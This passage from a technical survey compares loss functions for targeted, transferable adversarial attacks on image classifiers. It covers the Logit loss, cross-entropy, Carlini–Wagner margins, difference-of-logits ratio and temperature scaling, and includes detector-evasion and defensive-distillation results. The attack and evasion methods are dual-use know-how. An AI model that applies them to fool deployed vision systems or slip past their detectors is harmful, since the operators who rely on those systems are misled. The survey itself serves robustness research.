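| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 0.7 / 1.6 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 2.2 / 3.7 |

The advantage of the Logit loss depends heavily on the number of iterations. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, its lead over cross-entropy was 2.4 points after 20 iterations, 23.9 after 100 and 29.9 after 300. Most earlier studies stopped at 20, where the two losses differ little on this pair. Most of the gain came before iteration 100, but the last 200 iterations added 9.2 points under the Logit loss, compared with 3.2 under cross-entropy. A full run took about three seconds per image on one graphics processor, so the extra iterations add little time.

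With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the Logit loss was clearly ahead much sooner. After 20 iterations, ResNet-50 classified 33 of the 1,000 images as the target class, compared with 7 for cross-entropy. A better direction from the start could explain this early lead, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

The Logit loss more than doubled the success rate of transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, but over 90% of the images still failed to transfer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the Logit loss and cross-entropy differed by only a few images. Cross-entropy was slightly ahead on ResNet-50 after 100 iterations, and the Logit loss finished ahead there by five images out of 1,000.

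Random resizing makes each run slightly different, so Weng and colleagues averaged five runs. After 300 iterations, the transfer rate from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 was 11.6% with the Logit loss and 0.6% with cross-entropy, almost exactly as before. From Inception-v3, the Logit loss led by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. The Logit loss therefore has a large, repeatable advantage on three of the four surrogates and a slight one on Inception-v3.

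In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran both losses for 200 iterations and added a vision transformer, Swin, to the victim models. From ResNet-50, 13.4% of images transferred to Swin under the Logit loss and 5.2% under cross-entropy. From VGG-16, the rates were 6.5% and 0.1%. On the hardest pair, Inception-v3 to Swin, both rates were 0.2%.

They also used a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained on mildly altered images to make it more robust. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, this surrogate improved cross-entropy's transfer to DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, and slightly to Swin, but reduced it to VGG-16. The Logit loss stayed ahead on all four victims:

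| Victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| DenseNet-121 | 59.0% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 24.8% | 55.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 14.4% | 26.1% |
| Swin | 6.6% | 23.2% |

Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate raised the Logit loss's transfer success rate on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%, a bigger gain than switching from cross-entropy to the Logit loss had produced on that ResNet-50. Transfer therefore depends on both the objective and the surrogate, and a better objective does not make up for a poor surrogate.

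The advantage also holds at smaller perturbation limits, at least when the networks are similar. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested ten target classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On DenseNet-121, the Logit loss reached 12.6% at a limit of 4, 48.5% at 8 and 74.6% at 16, compared with 7.6%, 26.7% and 48.1% for cross-entropy. On Inception-v3, both losses reached only 0.2% at a limit of 4. Zhao and colleagues also found that the Logit loss did better in other settings, including low-ranked targets, mixed groups of surrogates and Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service.

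### Universal perturbations from a grey image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's label for many images. Attackers usually optimise it over many photographs. Zhao and colleagues instead ran the ordinary attack on a plain mid-grey image. They made one pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 300 iterations and a perturbation limit of 16, and added each pattern to all 1,000 test images.

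| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |

These figures measure how well a pattern carries over from the grey image to photographs, not from one network to another. Zeng, Cui and colleagues repeated the test for 100 classes and got similar results, including 64.9% for the Logit loss on VGG-16 and 19.2% for cross-entropy.

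A grey image contains no object that the attack could turn into something else, so a pattern that makes the network classify most photographs as a peacock must itself supply the evidence for "peacock". Zhao and colleagues report that the Logit loss produced patterns that resembled the target class more closely than those made with cross-entropy. The gradient formulas suggest a reason, although no experiment has isolated this effect. The Logit loss only raises the target logit. Cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the classes the network predicts for plain grey, which are unlikely to be the main rivals in a photograph of a dog or a truck.

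The clearest pictures of such patterns come from the robust ResNet-50, which Zeng, Cui and colleagues used because robust networks learn features that are closer to what people see. One pattern made with the Logit loss showed a single large chickadee. Patterns from ordinary networks may be much harder to recognise.

Zhao and colleagues found further signs of target-like content when they removed the perturbation limit. They started from random noise, ran the attack on ResNet-50 toward random targets, and averaged the results over 4,000 images. Under the Logit loss, 84.1% of the images transferred to DenseNet-121 and 74.2% to VGG-16, compared with 69.3% and 54.1% under cross-entropy. The Logit loss was not always best here either, since Po+Trip reached 88.1% on DenseNet-121. Some of the images showed recognisable traces of the target class, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that targeted transfer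 relies on features that both people and many networks can recognise. Still, about a quarter of the images made with the Logit loss failed on VGG-16, so the perturbation limit cannot be the only obstacle to transfer.

If strong targeted perturbations carry their own evidence, they should make a network's internal features more similar across different images. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that adding one targeted perturbation to many images had this effect. The effect was stronger for a perturbation made with momentum, smoothing and random resizing than for one made with plain I-FGSM, which transfers less well. The paper infers that perturbations that work on more images also tend to work on more networks.

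In Zhao and colleagues' results, this link does not hold when the surrogate changes. VGG-16 produced by far the most successful universal patterns, yet images attacked on it transferred to ResNet-50 only 11.2% of the time. A pattern can override the content of almost any photograph on one network and still depend on features that other networks do not use. The inference is safer when the attacks being compared use the same surrogate.

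### When a very large logit gives the image away

The Logit loss has no natural stopping point. Zhao and colleagues found that it eventually pushed the target logit to a very high value, which may be far above anything the network produces for a real photograph. This isn't visible in the target's probability, which rounds to 100% long before the logit stops rising.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, proposed using the hidden difference as a warning sign. They altered a picture of an arctic fox in three ways, and ResNet-50 labelled all three versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their logits were vastly different. Their detector sets a separate threshold for each class c, based on the logits of correctly classified training images:

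T_c = Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁)

Here Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which 25% and 75% of a class's logits fall, and a larger k raises the threshold. If Q₁ is 15, Q₃ is 20 and k is 3.9, the threshold is 39.5, and the detector flags any image whose largest logit exceeds it.

The thresholds rarely flagged genuine images. With k = 3, the false alarm rate on ImageNet ranged from 0.009% for ResNet-50 to 0.07% for Inception-v3. Ozbulak and colleagues then raised k until the detector flagged no genuine images in their data, which required k = 3.9 for ResNet-50.

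Ozbulak and colleagues' measure of success is harder to interpret. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they generated 500 adversarial images using two attacks and recorded the highest logit each attack reached. They calculated what share of the range from zero to that logit lay above the threshold. On ResNet-50, the average was 79%. A highest logit of 200 and a threshold of 42 would give this result, for example. They treat the figure as an approximate share of adversarial images detected, but that would be true only if the images' logits were spread evenly over the range. With a threshold of 42, an attack that usually stops at a logit of 30 would almost always escape detection.

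An attacker who knows about the detector can also evade it by raising the target logit to just below the threshold and stopping there. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and therefore proposed the detector as a first check that takes little computation, to be followed by stronger defences. Stopping early could make a Logit-loss attack transfer less well, since the loss's advantage grows over long runs. Ozbulak and colleagues did not measure this; they tested white-box attacks, using I-FGSM with cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

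Transfer attacks pose a further problem for the detector, because the attacker raises the target logit on the surrogate while the defender sees only the victim's logits. An image with an extreme target logit on a ResNet-50 surrogate may have an ordinary one on an Inception-v3 victim, even if the attack succeeds. The threshold would then catch only the images that transfer unusually strongly.

In 2020, the same research group tested a different kind of detector in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. They trained networks to tell genuine images from adversarial ones from their pixels, using 50,000 adversarial images from each attack. When the training and test images came from the same attack, these detectors were 94% to 99% accurate on images made with the single-logit loss, depending on the network, and 92% to 99% accurate on images made with cross-entropy and a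 sign step. The pattern of pixel changes can therefore reveal an attack even when its objective does not push the target logit very high.

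## Margin objectives: raising the target above its rivals

The Logit loss raises the target logit and leaves the other classes out of the gradient. A margin objective also includes the strongest rival, so it measures the target's lead over that rival, which determines whether the model predicts the target class. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the best-known margin objective in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They designed it for white-box attacks that change an image as little as possible, which explains much of its behavior in transfer attacks.

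### Carlini and Wagner's seven candidates

The attacks described so far fix a limit on the perturbation and lower the loss as far as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner instead searched for the smallest change that produces the target label. "The network outputs class t" is a yes-or-no condition and has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. They then minimised

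‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ is its size, and c is a positive constant that weighs success against size. If c is too small, the attack keeps the change tiny and fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. For each image, they searched for the smallest c that worked.

They compared seven choices of f on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 1,000 random cases with targets drawn at random from the wrong labels. In the table, p_r and z_r are the highest probability and the highest logit among the rivals, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of max(a, 0). The distortion is the Euclidean length of the change, averaged over successful attacks only.

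| Name | Function, as printed | Mean distortion | Success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| f1 | 1 − cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | max(p_r − p_t, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(p_r − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | max(z_r − z_t, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(z_r − z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two of the printed formulas, f1 and f5, must contain mistakes. f1 is negative when the target probability is low, so failed attacks would count as successes. f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

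Carlini and Wagner preferred f6, which needed the least distortion among the functions that always succeeded. The lower distortion figure for f2 is misleading because it excludes the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder cases. When they chose the most difficult target for each image, f2 succeeded only 18% of the time, while f6 still always succeeded.

These results come from attacks that used a change of variables to keep pixel values valid. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjust w. f6 also gave lower distortions than f1 under two other methods of keeping pixels in range, with 4.11 against 5.21 for one and 3.41 against 4.11 for the other.

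### Why the logit functions did better

Carlini and Wagner's explanation concerns the constant c. They found that the target logit rises almost linearly as an image moves from the original to the adversarial version. The target probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary with the target class.

This means that no single value of c works well for f4. The attack needs a very large c to move away from the original image, and the average in the paper's tests was about a million. Near the boundary, the gradient of f4 is far larger, so the same c overwhelms the distance term and the attack moves in whatever direction lowers f4 fastest. The gradient of f6 stays about the same from the original image to the boundary, so a single moderate c works.

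They gave the same explanation for f1, which they identified as cross-entropy and as the worst of the seven. The explanation doesn't fit ordinary cross-entropy. They describe a gradient equal to p_t, which is about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial one. But the derivative of −log p_t with respect to the target logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 near the original image. A different function, log(1 − p_t), has the derivative −p_t.

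The result for f7 also suggests that ordinary cross-entropy would have done well. If m = z_t − z_r is the ordinary margin, then f7 equals log(1 + exp(−m)) − log 2. Cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−M)), where M is the smoothed margin defined earlier. When one rival is far ahead of the others, M and m are almost equal, so f7 and cross-entropy differ by approximately the constant log 2. The distortion for f7 was 3.53, barely more than the 3.47 for f6. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against functions that are flat around the original image, but only weak evidence against cross-entropy.

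### Asking for a larger lead

The gradient of f6 has a simple form. Until the attack succeeds, the derivative is −1 for the target logit, +1 for the strongest rival's logit and zero for every other class. After that, all the derivatives are zero. To make the attack continue, Carlini and Wagner added a setting κ (kappa):

f = max(z_r − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the attack stops improving the margin as soon as the target logit equals the highest rival logit, while with κ = 20 it continues until the target logit is 20 higher. The images produced with the larger margin are called high-confidence adversarial examples.

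Because κ is measured in logits, the same value can be a large lead on one network and a small one on another. If two networks give the same labels but the first has logits ten times as large, a lead of 20 on the first corresponds to a lead of 2 on the second.

### How logit attacks defeated defensive distillation

The scale of the logits was also behind the apparent success of defensive distillation, a defence that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed. It trains two networks of the same size:

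1. The defender trains a first network with its logits divided by a temperature T before softmax.
2. The first network labels the training images with its probabilities, again at temperature T.
3. The defender trains a second network on these probabilities at temperature T.
4. In use, the second network runs at temperature 1.

The earlier evaluation reported that attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner showed that this was largely a numerical effect. During training, the second network learns logits about T times larger than usual to compensate for the division by T, and the logits stay large when the division is removed. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

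With logits this far apart, most of the probabilities underflow and the gradients computed through them become zero, which stalled the older attacks. In a targeted attack, whether the gradient vanishes depends on how the software computes the loss. The exact derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit is close to −1 at the start, but a program that rounds p_t to zero before taking its logarithm loses this gradient.

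Attacks using the logit margin bypass softmax, and they succeeded against distilled networks on every image in both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. Distillation raised the average distortion of the Euclidean version from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. If a higher temperature provided real protection, distortion should have risen with it, but the correlation between the two was −0.05 across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100.

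Dividing the logits by T before softmax also made one of the older attacks work, which supports the numerical explanation. Single-step FGSM still failed with this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

A logit-based attack can still fail if it compares the wrong logits. An older method chose which pixels to change by comparing the effect on the target logit with the summed effect on all the others. It would reject a change that raised the target logit by 10 if the change also raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class would still not become the prediction. The method failed on distilled networks, whose larger logits made these irrelevant changes larger too. Comparing the target logit with only the largest other logit avoids this problem.

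### The difference-of-logits ratio

A margin still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this dependence by dividing one difference between logits by another. Their targeted loss is

DLR_t = −(z_o − z_t) / (z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4)))

where o is the correct class and z_(k) is the k-th highest logit. DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, and the attack maximises it.

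Suppose the four highest logits are 10 for the correct class, 8 for another class, 6 for the target and 4 for a fourth class. The ratio is −(10 − 6) / (10 − 5) = −0.8. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −400/500, which is still −0.8. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. Enlarging the logits, as defensive distillation does, therefore can't weaken the loss.

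The untargeted version divides the correct class's lead over its strongest rival by z_(1) − z_(3). In a targeted attack, that denominator would equal the numerator if the correct class ranked first and the target third, as in the example. The loss would then be −1 whatever the logits, and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this.

The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Write the numerator as N = z_o − z_t and the denominator as D. Apart from the positive factor 1/D, which a sign step ignores, the direction that raises the loss is

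−∇N + (N/D)∇D

In the example, N/D is 0.8 and the direction is 0.6∇z_t − 0.2∇z_o − 0.4∇z_(4). The attack raises the target logit but puts twice as much weight on lowering the fourth class's logit as on lowering the correct class's. As the target catches up with the correct class, N approaches zero and the direction approaches the one given by the plain difference between their logits.

The targeted ratio becomes positive when the target's logit exceeds that of the correct class, even if a third class has a higher logit than both. This is harmless for Croce and Hein's purpose of measuring how often a defended network can be made to err, because they try several targets in turn and count any wrong label as a success. An attacker who needs one particular label would have to check separately that the network predicts it.

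### What the ratio adds in white-box tests

Croce and Hein combined the loss with Auto-PGD (APGD), an iterative attack that starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and restarts from the best image found so far. They ran APGD on 43 defended networks and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. The average was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner margin and 48.53% with the untargeted ratio.

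Most of the improvement thus came from replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits. Dividing by a second difference added less than a point on average. A small gain would be expected, since the sign step already makes an attack on the margin insensitive to scale unless the numbers become too large or small to store. But the ratio was more dependable. Across all the versions of the attack compared, the margin did up to 21 points worse than the ratio on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

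Cross-entropy sometimes failed almost completely. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted ratio reduced it to zero. But in all nine tests against defences that add randomness to the network, cross-entropy lowered accuracy more than the untargeted ratio did, in one case to 9.15% compared with 13.85%.

Targeting several classes in turn worked better than repeating an untargeted attack. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of the untargeted ratio with one run toward each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs were stronger in 35 of 36 cases. For one network, they lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

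These findings shaped AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test suite. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted ratio and nine target classes, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change causing an error, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks without randomness, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used AutoAttack to assess more than 120 defences.

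A loss that finds errors well does not necessarily measure a network's robustness well. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that ranking networks by their worst-case loss can reverse their ranking by robust accuracy. Their proof covers cross-entropy, the ratio and other losses based on margins. These losses give different values to different correctly classified images, whereas accuracy counts them all the same. A network that is always right by a narrow margin can therefore have a worse loss than one that an attacker can nearly always fool. The result applies to comparing networks and does not affect how useful these losses are for finding errors.

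### Combining losses in one attack

Running nine targeted attacks takes much longer than running one untargeted attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried to get the same strength from a single run by using cross-entropy and the ratio one after the other. APGD computes a starting gradient before its main loop, and their simplest variant uses cross-entropy for that gradient and the untargeted ratio for the loop.

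A refined variant adds a few steps at the beginning of the loop. Each step takes the class ranked tenth for each image and uses the targeted ratio in reverse to push the image away from that class. Once the tenth-ranked classes stop changing between steps, the attack switches to the ordinary untargeted ratio.

The table gives their results for WRN-28-10, a wide residual network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10.

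| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 272 |
| Untargeted ratio only | 68.23% | 276 |
| Ratio first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| Cross-entropy first, then ratio | 67.67% | 276 |
| Refined variant | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted ratio | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The refined variant came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Across all twelve combinations of network, dataset and perturbation limit, it trailed by at most 0.70 points. The order of the losses also matters, because starting with the ratio and finishing with cross-entropy produced a weaker attack than using the ratio alone.

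Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest that cross-entropy gives strong initial gradients and the ratio keeps the later optimisation stable. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show why a single starting gradient makes such a difference. It may simply move the attack to a better starting point for optimising the ratio.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity cite MOS-Attack (2025), which optimises several losses at once instead of switching between them. They also describe an earlier loss, Minimal Difference, which focuses on lowering every logit that exceeds the target's, whereas the Carlini–Wagner margin lowers only the highest non-target logit.

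All these experiments measure success on the network under attack. A method can gain a fraction of a point on that measure by finding errors that depend on fine details of the network, and such errors are unlikely to transfer to other networks.

### Why the margin suits small changes better than transfer

Carlini and Wagner's attack benefits from f6 becoming zero on success. Only the distance term then remains, and minimizing it moves the image back toward the original until the target's logit is barely the highest. The final image therefore lies close to the surrogate's boundary between two classes. A victim network's boundaries are in slightly different places, so it can easily assign such an image to a class other than the target.

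An attack with a fixed perturbation limit has no distance term. If it uses f6 with κ = 0, the gradient becomes zero once the attack succeeds, and only momentum from earlier steps, if any, can still change the image. Random resizing weakens this effect because a newly resized copy of the image may lose the target label, making the gradient nonzero again. Even so, the attack only corrects small shortfalls, so the target logit never gains a large lead over its rivals.

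A larger κ should therefore improve transfer, and on MNIST it did. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks with the same architecture on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, where it approached 100%. When the victim was trained with defensive distillation, the same result required κ = 40. But with a shared architecture and only ten classes, this test was far easier than transferring an adversarial ImageNet image from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3.

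Zhao and colleagues compared the Logit loss with the Carlini–Wagner loss at several values of κ, in single-surrogate attacks on ImageNet. They plotted transfer rates over the course of the attack but did not tabulate them. The Logit loss had a much higher transfer rate at every setting. Raising κ increased the Carlini–Wagner loss's transfer rate up to a point, then reduced it.

They also ran the loss without κ, and it did about as well as with a well-chosen κ. If "without κ" means that they removed the cut-off altogether, the early stop cannot explain the gap, because a margin that could grow without limit still transferred less well than the target logit alone. The main remaining difference between the two objectives is the term that lowers the strongest rival. Zhao and colleagues suggested that lowering other classes is unnecessary for transfer and may keep the target logit from rising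 as high as it otherwise would.

The way the margin selects a rival may add to the problem. Suppose two rivals have logits of 8.0 and 7.9. Only the higher one contributes to the margin's gradient. If a step lowers it by 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged, the highest rival logit falls by just 0.1, and the next step targets the other rival. When many classes have similar logits, the attack can spend many steps alternating among them. Momentum reduces this alternation by averaging over recent gradients, but the surrogate's logits still determine which rivals enter the average.

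Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, described a similar weakness in untargeted attacks. In their example, three classes have probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and the first is correct. A step on cross-entropy changes the logits in proportion to −0.36, 0.29 and 0.07. A step on the margin changes them in proportion to −1, 1 and 0, which takes the shortest route to the boundary with the runner-up and ignores the third class. (The margin is what remains of cross-entropy when the temperature becomes very low.)

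The margin loss takes the shortest route to an error, so it works quickly but does not move the image far from its original class. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance by recording the correct class's rank after the attack, from 1 for the top class to 1,000 for the bottom. After 20 iterations on ResNet-50, both losses had fooled the network on every image, but the correct class's average rank was about 390 with the margin loss and 753 with cross-entropy.

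The difference persisted on other networks. In attacks with momentum, smoothing and random resizing, DenseNet-121 misclassified 98.1% of the images made with the margin and 99.3% of those made with cross-entropy, but the correct class's average rank was 78 with the margin and 221 with cross-entropy. The usual success rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts any error as a success. A weak effect on the logits is less likely to be enough in a targeted attack, since the target's logit must exceed those of all 999 other classes. Zhang and colleagues did not test the margin in targeted attacks, so applying the result to them is an inference.

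Zhao and colleagues also observed that the Carlini–Wagner loss converged slowly and, early in the attack, transferred even less well than cross-entropy, which implies that it later caught up or moved ahead. If concentrating on one or two rivals were the only reason cross-entropy transfers poorly, the Carlini–Wagner loss should have stayed behind, because it concentrates entirely on one. Something else must also limit cross-entropy late in the attack, perhaps shrinking gradients or rounding errors.

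### Lowering chosen rivals

Work after Zhao and colleagues' found that lowering certain rival logits helps, provided that they are chosen differently and weighted less than in the margin, although Zhao and colleagues' result might suggest leaving the rivals alone.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that the victim model often reverts to the original class, as in their bulbul example. A margin computed on the surrogate cannot correct this, because the original class is no longer the strongest rival there and so drops out of the gradient.

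They therefore kept the original class o in the objective throughout:

L = −(z_t − β₁z_o), with β₁ = 0.2

Setting β₁ to 0 gives the Logit loss, and setting it to 1 gives the full difference between the target and original-class logits. In feature space, the descent direction is W_t − 0.2W_o, which is the same at every iteration because the loss never switches rivals or reaches a cut-off. Po+Trip's triplet term also pushes the image away from the original class, but it becomes zero once the target is slightly ahead.

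Other likely classes often resemble the target, so lowering them could lower the target too. Zeng and colleagues handled this by removing the part of the gradient that the rivals share with the main objective. Their attack works in two stages:

1. For the first 150 of 200 iterations, it minimises L.
2. It then finds ten classes with high scores on the partly altered image and adds up their logits.
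3. For the last 50 iterations, it computes the gradient g of L and the gradient h of this sum. It keeps only the part of h at right angles to g:

h_⊥ = h − ((h·g) / (g·g)) g

4. It replaces g with g + β₂h_⊥, where β₂ = 0.5, and takes the usual step that lowers the loss.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the direction that raises the main objective's target is (1, 0) and the direction that raises a similar rival is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting half the rival's direction gives (0.6, −0.3), which cuts progress toward the target by 40%. Removing the shared part first leaves (0, 0.6) for the rival, and subtracting half of that gives (1, −0.3), which keeps all of that progress. The rival's score still rises by 0.62, compared with 0.8 when nothing is subtracted, because the attack no longer opposes the part the two directions share.

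In the real attack, this separation is only approximate. The attack takes the sign of the combined gradient, which does not generally preserve right angles between vectors. Momentum also mixes in gradients from earlier iterations, when L was different.

As with the assigned targets, the combined method improved transfer from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 when the target was the class that the network rated least likely for the original image:

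| Surrogate | Victim | Logit loss | With suppression |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 38.6% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 18.3% | 21.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 3.5% | 4.0% |

With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.1. Each point represents ten images, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

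Suppression also improved attacks built on several surrogates at once. When Zeng and colleagues built images on three of the four networks and tested them on the fourth, suppression raised the average transfer rate from 65.0% to 67.9%, with the largest gain on Inception-v3, from 30.7% to 34.8%. In tests with ten target classes and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised transfer to DenseNet-121 from 12.6% to 15.0% at a perturbation limit of 4, but only from 74.6% to 75.5% at 16. All these comparisons use both forms of suppression together, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from lowering the original class and how much from lowering the other ten.

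*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies the same weakness in the Logit loss, which does nothing to suppress the original class, and calls it unbalanced optimisation. The paper's balanced logit loss raises the target's logit and lowers the original class's, as in the first stage of Zeng and colleagues' method.

The paper also proposes an adversarial optimisation scheme that transforms the logits before they enter an existing loss, to counter both the shrinking gradients of cross-entropy and the growing gradients of Po+Trip. It reports considerable gains in targeted transfer on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including attacks toward low-ranked targets and on defended networks. If the attack normalises its momentum, these gains must come from changing the gradient's direction rather than its size.

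How much it helps to lower the original class's logit seems to depend on how close the target already is. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank in the surrogate's predictions for the unaltered image. Cross-entropy transferred better than the Logit loss when the target was the runner-up (89.9% vs. 83.8%), but the Logit loss did better when the target ranked tenth (81.3% vs. 76.7%) or last (52.8% vs. 25.1%). A runner-up already has a fairly high logit, so the original class is the main obstacle and lowering its logit helps a lot. When the target is at the bottom of the ranking, its own logit must rise a lot before any single rival matters much.

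Either of two differences could explain why the Carlini–Wagner margin transfers worse than the Logit loss while Zeng and colleagues' objective transfers better. The margin gives the strongest rival the same weight as the target, while Zeng and colleagues give the original class a fifth of the target's weight. The margin also lowers whichever rival currently leads on the surrogate, whereas their objective always lowers the original class. Varying β₁ from 0 to 1 while suppressing the original class, then repeating the test with the strongest rival, would separate the two effects.

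## Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature

The Carlini–Wagner margin penalizes only one non-target logit, and the Logit loss penalizes none. An attacker can move between these extremes by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before computing cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues took this idea from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the softened probabilities of another. Ordinary cross-entropy, the margin and (under one condition) the Logit loss are the same objective at different temperatures.

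### One formula and its limits

Cross-entropy on the divided logits is −z_t/T + log Σ_j exp(z_j/T). Multiplying it by T puts all temperatures on the same scale and leaves a sign step unchanged, because T is a positive constant:

L_T = −z_t + T·log Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The first term is the Logit loss. The other classes affect the loss only through the second term, and T controls how their influence is spread. The derivatives have the same form as before, p_t − 1 for the target and p_i for each other class, but the probabilities are now computed from the logits divided by T.

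At T = 1, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy.

As T approaches 0, the highest logit dominates the sum. With N classes, the sum is at least exp(z_max/T) and at most N times that, so the second term lies between z_max and z_max + T·log N. The difference vanishes as T shrinks, and the loss becomes

z_max − z_t = max(z_r − z_t, 0)

where z_r is the logit of the strongest rival. This is the Carlini–Wagner hinge with κ = 0.

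As T grows, every z_j/T becomes small, and exp(z_j/T) is close to 1 + z_j/T. The second term then approaches T·log N + z̄, where z̄ is the mean of all the logits. Since T·log N does not depend on the image, it has no gradient, and the attack in effect minimises

z̄ − z_t

Zhang and colleagues derived both limits from the gradients. They had already proposed the high-temperature limit as a loss called Relative Cross-Entropy, which is the cross-entropy for one class minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. The term log Σ exp(z_j) appears in every cross-entropy and cancels, leaving exactly z̄ − z_t.

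### A worked example

The smoothed margin from the discussion of cross-entropy has a version for each temperature:

M_T = z_t − T·log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i/T)

The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p_t)∇M_T. Temperature changes both the factor 1 − p_t, which sets the size of the gradient, and M_T, which sets its direction.

In the table's example, the target has a logit of 10 and its three rivals have logits of 6, 3 and 1. The second column gives 1 − p_t, the total push against the rivals, and the other columns give each rival's share.

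| T | Total push | Rival at 6 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 99.7% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.019 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.74 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The change in the second column would not affect a sign step in exact arithmetic, but the change in the shares can. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 0.5 and the strongest rival's at a rate of 0.6, and leaves the other two logits unchanged. M_T then changes at a rate of 0.5 minus 0.6 times the strongest rival's share. This rate is −0.07 at T = 1 and +0.19 at T = 5, so the attack darkens the pixel at T = 1 and brightens it at T = 5.

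With 1,000 classes the contrast is much sharper. Zhang and colleagues found that, on unaltered images, ResNet-50's highest logit averaged 16.9 and the standard deviation across classes averaged 2.45. If the other 999 logits followed a bell curve with that spread, the original class would receive about 99.9% of the push at the start of an attack at T = 1, but only 2.5% at T = 5 and 0.1% at T = 100. These figures are rough because real logits may not follow a bell curve. Still, even at T = 5, the loss probably starts out much closer to the Logit loss than to cross-entropy.

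### When a very high temperature equals the Logit loss
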